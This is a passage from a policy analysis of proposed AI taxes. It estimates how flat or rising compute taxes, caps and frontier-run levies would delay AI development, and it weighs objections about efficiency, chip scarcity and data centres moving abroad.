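| Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff | Data centre receipts | Revenue | Outline from August 2026, with a draft promised for the autumn |
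| Sanders's bill | Shares in large AI companies | Sharing gains | Introduced |
| Kelly's fund | Not specified | Sharing gains | Policy outline |
| Windfall clause | Enormous profits, by voluntary agreement | Sharing gains | Academic proposal |
| Irwin and colleagues | Tokens sold for final use | Revenue and sharing gains | Academic proposal |
| Avi-Yonah | Income, at a rate based on harm | Changing conduct | Academic proposal |
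| Choi and Connell | Use of AI, at a rate tied to wages or jobs | Changing conduct | Academic proposal |

### Where the profits are

An excess-profits tax would currently raise little or nothing from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two best-known companies that specialise in AI models. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter, after an operating profit the quarter before, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

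These losses could also reduce the tax on later profits. If a company loses $40 billion and then earns $40 billion, a tax that lets it carry losses forward would collect nothing in either period. Under a cash-flow tax, which in theory does not affect investment decisions, the government would pay companies while they were losing money. If OpenAI's operating loss had equalled its loss for tax purposes, a 25% cash-flow tax would have refunded it about $2.7 billion for that quarter.

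A 3% tax on revenue would have raised $300 million from OpenAI and $510 million from Anthropic in the same quarter. But it would have increased OpenAI's losses and could have made some services not worth selling. A levy on shares can raise money before a company makes a profit, because its share price depends on what investors expect it to earn later.

Companies that supply chips and servers for AI already earn large profits. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, made about $73 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025, on shareholders' equity of about $79 billion. If a normal return on that equity were 10%, about $65 billion of the profit would count as excess. Microsoft, one of the largest cloud companies, made about $102 billion in the year to June 2025, although much of that came from ordinary software.

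If an excess-profits tax took only economic rent, Nvidia would have no reason to charge more for its chips or sell fewer, so the tax could raise a lot of money while barely slowing AI. The $65 billion probably overstates the rent, because company accounts leave out much of the value of past research. Large profits also encourage rivals to develop competing chips. If those rivals expected heavy taxes on their profits too, fewer might try, and chips could stay expensive for longer.

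## Would a tax on compute slow AI development?

No study has measured whether a tax on compute slows AI development. Virginia's electricity tax is only five months old, and no government has taxed AI training itself. Any answer has to rely on arithmetic, what companies pay for chips and how other industries have responded to taxes. These suggest that a flat 20% tax would delay the growth of training compute by weeks. A rate that rose steeply every year, or a cap on compute, could slow it much more.

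### Slowing AI on purpose

Some supporters of a tax mainly want to slow the spread of AI through workplaces. Simon Johnson, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, told the Wall Street Journal that a compute tax was "a sensible policy lever to consider in order to slow down automation" (quoted in Cato Institute, 2026). Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wants an AI tax to slow job losses and pay for a jobs programme. If jobs disappear over ten years instead of five, more people can retrain or retire first.

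Others want to slow the development of more capable models. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof proposes taxing the compute that each large AI company uses for research and development, at a rate that rises with the amount used. A hard cap would limit each company's total, and a second cap would limit any single training run. The blogger argues that preparation for a dangerous ability is most useful shortly before models acquire it, when researchers can experiment on similar but weaker systems. The blogger is unsure whether a slowdown will ever be desirable, but argues that governments should have the tools ready.

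This plan uses a tax to address harms that grow gradually with AI's abilities, such as social disruption, and caps to address harms that could begin suddenly, such as losing control of a model. Under a tax, the companies that value extra compute most can still buy it, and the government raises money to spend on adapting to AI.

A tax can also single out large general-purpose models, for example by charging for a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) multiplied by the amount of its training data. If the rate were set so that a model with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of data owed $1 billion, a skin-cancer detector with 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of images would owe about 73 cents. If the tax were on data alone and the large model still owed $1 billion, the detector would owe $160,000. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by data,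 so the first design works much like a tax on FLOP.

### Objections to a compute tax

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, objects that AI already helps with drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection, and that a compute tax would make all of these more expensive, according to PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026). Restrepo also warns that a heavy tax could push American AI development overseas.

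Brian Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, accepts that the tax would slow automation but thinks it is about as bad as a tax can be. He relies on Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees's result that governments should tax what people consume, not what firms use in production. Suppose a drug company can test a set of molecules with $100,000 of computing or $110,000 of laboratory work. A 20% compute tax raises the cost of computing to $120,000, so the company chooses the laboratory. The tests now use $10,000 more in resources, and the government collects no compute tax.

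Albrecht adds that data centres are capital, and that taxing capital that can easily move tends to lower workers' wages. Computing might even deserve a subsidy, because companies that improve it don't capture all the benefits. But Albrecht is generally wary of arguments from side effects, because people can use them to justify almost any tax or subsidy.

Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* accepts that a compute tax would reduce AI use, as cigarette taxes reduce smoking, but objects that computing is not a vice. It quotes Korinek and Lockwood, who compare the tax to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution".

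These are good reasons not to tax compute just to raise money. They are weaker if faster AI development is itself harmful, because the result about production assumes that the taxed input causes no such harm. They also don't show that the tax would fail to slow AI.

*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from ITIF, a Washington think tank that studies technology policy, argues that a tax on compute would slow American productivity growth and drive AI investment to other countries, while doing little to slow AI worldwide. How much of this is right depends on the size of the tax and on whether companies can move abroad.

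### What Virginia's rate adds to the price of compute

Virginia's tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour is tiny compared with the price of AI computing. A modern AI chip and its share of the cooling and other equipment draw about 1 to 1.5 kilowatts, so the tax adds 1.1 to 1.7 cents an hour, while renting the chip costs several dollars an hour. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median advertised price of $5.45 for the newest generation in November 2026. For Nvidia's B200, a leading chip, Сизов (2026) reports $6.62 on one index and $8.92 on another in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, a Ukrainian account of a TechCrunch report.

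The tax therefore adds 0.1% to 0.3% to the rent. If AI companies cut their compute by the same percentage, the tax would delay the growth of compute by less than a day. To add 20% to a rent of $6.62, Virginia would have to charge about 88 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 80 times the current rate.

### A 20% tax

Suppose a government taxes all compute at 20%, and a company's budget for compute stays the same, tax included. The company can now buy 1/1.2, or 83.3%, of what it would have bought, a cut of 16.7%. If its training compute quadruples every year, the delay formula from the start gives

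delay = ln(1.2) / ln(4) = 0.13 years

or about seven weeks. At the fivefold growth that Epoch AI reports for the leading language models, the delay is six weeks.

A fixed budget doesn't mean one that never grows. It means that the company spends as much each year as it would have spent without the tax. This is the same as assuming an elasticity of 1, and the delay is proportional to that number. The table shows the result for other elasticities. The last column gives the yearly tax on a company that had planned to spend $40 billion on compute, which Epoch AI estimates is about Anthropic's current rate of spending:

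| Company's response | Cut in compute | Delay at fourfold growth | Delay at fivefold growth | Tax paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys as much as before | none | none | none | $8.0 billion |
| Elasticity of 0.5 | 9% | 3.4 weeks | 3 weeks | $7.3 billion |
| Fixed budget | 17% | 7 weeks | 6 weeks | $6.7 billion |
| Elasticity of 2 | 31% | 14 weeks | 12 weeks | $5.6 billion |

Gordon and Patel argue in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that an AI tax that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI down, because one that sharply reduces AI use shrinks its own base. The same reasoning applies to a tax on compute.

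The delay also depends on what the government taxes. Servers account for 60% of the total cost of owning a large AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A 20% tax on servers alone would therefore raise the cost of compute by about 12%, and the delay would be under four weeks.

The same 20% tax would cause a longer delay if compute were growing more slowly, which may soon happen. Companies have increased training compute partly by training for longer, and the length of the biggest runs has grown by about 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI expects this growth to stop by around 2027, because runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. If nothing replaced it, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year, and the delay would be seven and a half weeks. The largest AI companies have also been increasing their compute faster than the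 world's supply of chips has grown, which Epoch AI points out can't continue indefinitely. If their compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, as the computing power of chips sold each quarter does now, the delay would be about ten weeks.

A short delay would also limit the economic damage that ITIF fears. If a flat tax of this size barely slows AI development, the slowdown can't do enormous harm. ITIF cites official projections that American productivity will grow by only 1.4% a year over the next decade, and says AI could help bring growth closer to that of the 1960s, when it often exceeded 3%. If AI raised growth from 1.4% to 3%, getting those gains six weeks late would leave output about 0.2% lower than it would have been. The tax would also make AI more expensive to use, which would put off some customers, so the total loss would be larger.

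### Falling costs

The cost of getting a given result from AI is falling so fast that the drop would soon offset a tax on compute. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, costs would fall enough to offset a 20% tax in 26 days, so a customer waiting for an AI service to become affordable would have to wait that much longer.

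*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that costs fall fivefold to tenfold a year, which would make the wait four to six weeks. Estimates vary a lot with the test. One study it cites found that costs fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2-fold on another.

These figures measure the cost of running models, not of training better ones, so they are better evidence of how fast AI spreads than of how fast it advances. Part of the fall in prices is unrelated to efficiency. In 2026, token prices plunged while chip rents rose. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes this partly to a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic and partly to cheaper open models. The price war can't last forever, and a tax would have more effect on prices once it ends.

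### Rising rates and caps

A flat tax delays every later level of compute by the same amount, but growth then continues as fast as before. This makes it a poor way to give researchers more time at a critical stage. If compute grows fivefold a year, it takes 2.9 years to increase a hundredfold, with or without the tax. The tax only makes that period start and end six weeks later.

To stretch the period, the government would have to keep raising the rate. Suppose it wants to reduce growth from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, and companies' budgets follow their old path. The price of compute including tax must then double each year compared with the price before tax:

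| | Tax rate | Compute compared with no tax |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100% | 50% |
| Year 2 | 300% | 25% |
| Year 3 | 700% | 12.5% |
| Year 4 | 1,500% | 6.25% |

With the tax, a hundredfold increase would take five years instead of 2.9. But few taxes have reached such rates, and companies that expected them would buy as much compute as they could beforehand, as car buyers do before a new tax. In four years, avoiding the tax would save them 15 times the price of the compute.

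A tax of a fixed dollar amount per FLOP would become a larger share of the price of compute as chips improved, even if the law didn't change. Epoch AI finds that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If that continued and compute prices followed, a tax equal to 20% of the price today would equal 44% in two years and almost 100% in four. The delay would grow from six weeks to about five months. When the price of renting compute rises, as it did in 2026, the tax becomes a smaller share of it.

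A cap limits the amount of compute directly, so the government doesn't need to know how companies respond to prices. A cap that rose 2.5-fold a year would hold growth to that rate even if companies were willing to pay the taxes in the table, provided the government could enforce it. A constant tax rate slows companies less as AI becomes more useful, because they are willing to pay more for compute. But nobody knows beforehand how much a cap will cost. If better models turn out to be worth far more than the government expected, companies could still build the most valuable ones under a tax by paying it, whereas a cap would block them at any price.

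Any limit also becomes harder to maintain over time. While companies wait, chips and methods keep improving, so each unit of permitted compute achieves more and a company that breaks the rules gains more. If the government then lifts the limit, companies can quickly make several years of progress. felipecalerof calls this build-up of potential progress an overhang, and argues that a six-month pause ending shortly before the critical stage could leave slightly less time in that stage than no pause at all, because companies would move through it faster. However, a long slowdown would reduce chip sales, and chip makers might then improve their products more slowly.

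A tax or cap on final training runs alone would also miss most of the compute that produces new models. These runs take only about 10% of the compute that AI companies use for research and development, although that estimate comes mostly from one company in one year. The rest goes to experiments and other work such as producing training data. A limit on all research and development compute would be harder to enforce, because a company could record research as customer use.

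### Scarce chips

A tax on compute may slow AI development very little while chip factories are running at full capacity, because most of the tax would come out of the chip makers' profits. With an elasticity of 1 for demand and 0.1 for supply, a 20% tax would reduce the quantity of compute by about 2% and delay its growth by about four days.

Recent evidence on compute scarcity is mixed. Сизов reports two indexes of B200 rents, which rose by 20% and 40% in three months. The smaller rise is as large as the tax considered here, yet Сизов finds few signs that demand for compute is falling. This is weak evidence about the effect of a tax, because growing demand probably caused much of the rise. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. New American restrictions on serving Chinese customers may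 have contributed, since one cloud company's chief executive thinks they could return about a gigawatt of computing capacity to the market.

Scarcity of chips protects buyers from the tax only if the tax applies to every use of them. Suppose the government taxes training but not the running of finished models. A data centre owner can rent its chips to companies that run finished models, so it has no reason to accept less from a developer that wants to train one. The developer would bear most of the tax and buy less compute for training, even though the world had just as many chips. Epoch AI finds that the leading AI companies probably use less than half of all AI compute, so there are plenty of other buyers.

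Over several years, lower profits could also lead chip makers to build fewer factories, which would make the long-run delay larger than four days.

### Companies in a race

AI companies that are racing each other may care less about price than ordinary buyers. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending on compute is tripling each year. A company whose budget is growing that fast might absorb a 20% tax by raising a little more money.

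But companies in a race may still buy less compute when it is taxed. Suppose two companies compete for a market worth $100 billion, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the compute they buy. Each does best by spending $25 billion, whatever compute costs, so their budgets are fixed, as assumed above. After a 20% tax, each still spends $25 billion but gets a sixth less compute, and neither falls behind.

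The result is different if companies need a minimum amount of compute to compete. Suppose that amount costs $20 billion, and more compute doesn't help. Each company expects to gain $50 billion, so both will pay a 20% or even a 100% tax without cutting back. Only a rate above 150% would drive one of them out, and the other would carry on alone. Real AI development probably has elements of both examples, because a company needs a lot of compute to train a competitive model, but more compute still helps.

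Companies can also spend only what investors and customers will give them. Phillips reports that AI shares fell sharply in 2026, that borrowing costs are rising, and that businesses' spending on AI has slowed even as they use it more. If a tax convinced investors that AI profits would take longer to arrive, budgets could shrink, making the delay longer than six weeks. If the tax permanently reduced growth from fivefold to 4.5-fold a year, a hundredfold increase would take ten weeks longer, not counting the tax's direct effect on how much compute the money buys.

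A tax on American companies alone would help their foreign rivals. For this reason, felipecalerof expects a slowdown to make sense only if countries reach an agreement or the United States gets far enough ahead of China to act by itself. In the second case, each month of delay would narrow the American lead.

### Better methods instead of more compute

When firms had to pay for carbon, they mostly found cleaner ways to produce the same goods. A compute tax would similarly give AI companies more reason to find methods that need less compute, and those methods would offset part of the tax's effect on how fast AI's abilities grow.

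A small increase in the rate at which methods improve would be enough to offset the cut in compute. Suppose better methods already make each unit of compute three times as productive every year, and the tax encourages companies to raise this to 3.2 times. The extra progress would make up for the 16.7% cut in compute in a little under three years.

The tax would also make efficiency research more expensive, because researchers find better methods by running many experiments, and some new methods only prove useful in very large models. Taxing every use of compute would therefore both encourage this research and slow it, and nobody knows which effect is larger. A tax on final training runs alone would push companies towards efficiency research much more strongly, because the experiments would be untaxed.

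Companies might also respond to the tax by cutting compute for work that the government would rather protect. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) divides a leading AI company's compute between research that makes models more capable, research on safety, and serving customers. Safety research usually brings in the least money, so it might be the first thing a company cuts when compute becomes more expensive. A government could exempt it from the tax, but companies would then have a reason to describe other work as safety research.

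AI models increasingly do AI research, so progress may speed up as they improve. If this made effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) grow 25-fold a year, a 20% tax would delay that growth by only three weeks. The people who most want to slow AI development expect progress to be fastest at the critical stage, which is when a flat tax would delay it the least.

### The first developer and those who follow

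A flat tax on compute also charges the same for two training runs of the same size, even if one produces the most capable model in the world and the other only matches an existing model. This doesn't matter for carbon, because each tonne does about the same harm. But the first company to develop a dangerous ability may add much more risk than the tenth, because it shows rivals that the ability is possible and puts pressure on them to match it.

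A government could instead tax only training runs that come close to the largest so far, and charge more for larger runs. Suppose the largest run used 10²⁶ FLOP, and the tax is $10 for every 10¹⁸ FLOP above 30% of that amount. A company that trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP owes nothing, while one that uses 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP owes $1.7 billion. That second run is now the largest, which doubles the threshold, so a competitor that then trains an equally large model owes $1.4 billion.

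Companies would then save money by letting another company go first. That would slow the leaders, which is the purpose of the tax, but the followers would catch up. With more companies close to the frontier, competition could intensify. Compute is also an imperfect measure of who is ahead, since a company with better methods could pass the leader while staying under the threshold.

The tenth developer isn't always harmless either. If criminals might misuse a model, each additional company that offers the same ability gives them another place to get it. How much unemployment AI causes, however, depends mostly on how many people use it and for what. To address this, felipecalerof suggests a tax on the use of AI that rises with a model's ability. The proposal assumes that more capable models replace workers while weaker ones help them, which is uncertain. Free, downloadable models would limit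 the rate, because companies would switch to them if the tax on the best commercial models became too high.

### Would data centres move?

A company can avoid a local tax on compute by moving its computing elsewhere. ITIF says that AI companies are already looking abroad as American opposition to data centres grows. It lists Brazil and Mexico as the newest favourites and the United Arab Emirates as a long-standing competitor. Albrecht expects a tax to push training to Canada, the Gulf states or anywhere else with cheap electricity and low taxes. Training is easier to move than most computing because no customer is waiting for an instant reply.

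The best evidence on how much taxes influence where companies locate comes from tax breaks, and it is disputed. In 2019 Virginia's legislative auditors estimated that 90% of the data centre investment that benefited from the state's sales tax exemption would not have come to Virginia without it. But in 2018 the economist Timothy Bartik reviewed 30 studies of business incentives in general and concluded that they typically change between 2% and 25% of companies' location decisions.

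Data centres may respond more to a sales tax than most businesses do, because servers make up most of their costs and need replacing every few years. A tax of about 6% would add between 3 and 4% to the total cost of a data centre, and companies could build instead in one of the dozens of other states that have offered similar exemptions. But northern Virginia also had fast internet connections, available power and a large cluster of existing data centres, which would have attracted some companies anyway. The 90% estimate is therefore probably too high, though nobody can observe where companies would have built without the exemption. States that have recently ended their exemptions should provide better evidence, because researchers can compare them with states that haven't.

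This dispute is awkward for some critics. If tax breaks hardly affect where companies build, Virginia is wasting most of the $1.9 billion a year that its exemption costs, but a modest tax would drive few data centres away. If companies respond as strongly as the auditors estimated, the exemption attracts a lot of investment, and a state that taxed compute heavily would lose nearly all new construction.

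The size of the tax matters as much as how companies respond to it. A one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI. If the owner recovers the $38 billion over five years, the total cost is about $8.5 billion a year. Virginia's electricity tax would add at most $96 million a year, or about 1%, which is unlikely to outweigh the advantage of a better power supply. A 20% tax would add $1.7 billion a year, enough to justify considerable inconvenience to avoid it.

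Moving from one state to another also does not slow AI in the country as a whole. The effect of a national tax depends on how easily companies can build abroad, which is harder than moving between states. A very large data centre takes about two years to build even in a good location, and needs as much power as a city. If a tax led a company to abandon a half-planned American site and start again in Brazil, the move could delay that part of its computing by far more than six weeks. Once the foreign site was running, though, the delay would stop growing and the American tax would no longer apply.

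Export rules limit where a company could move its training to avoid a tax on compute. The United States restricts where companies can send its most advanced chips, and the new restrictions cover data centres outside China that serve Chinese users. China's own chips are not yet a good substitute. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. So an American company could not simply move its training to China, but it could move it to a country on good terms with the United States, such as Canada or the United Arab Emirates.

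If chip production limits the world's compute, every chip that doesn't go to an American data centre will go to one somewhere else. A tax that depended on a data centre's location would then have a leakage rate close to 100%, and would change where AI companies train models but not how much they train. The United States could avoid much of this leakage by taxing American companies' compute wherever it takes place, or by taxing advanced chips when their designers sell them. Nvidia designs the chips that most of the world's AI companies want, so a buyer in Brazil would pay the same tax as one in Virginia. Buyers could still turn to Chinese chips, and a high tax would give Huawei a larger market in which to improve them.
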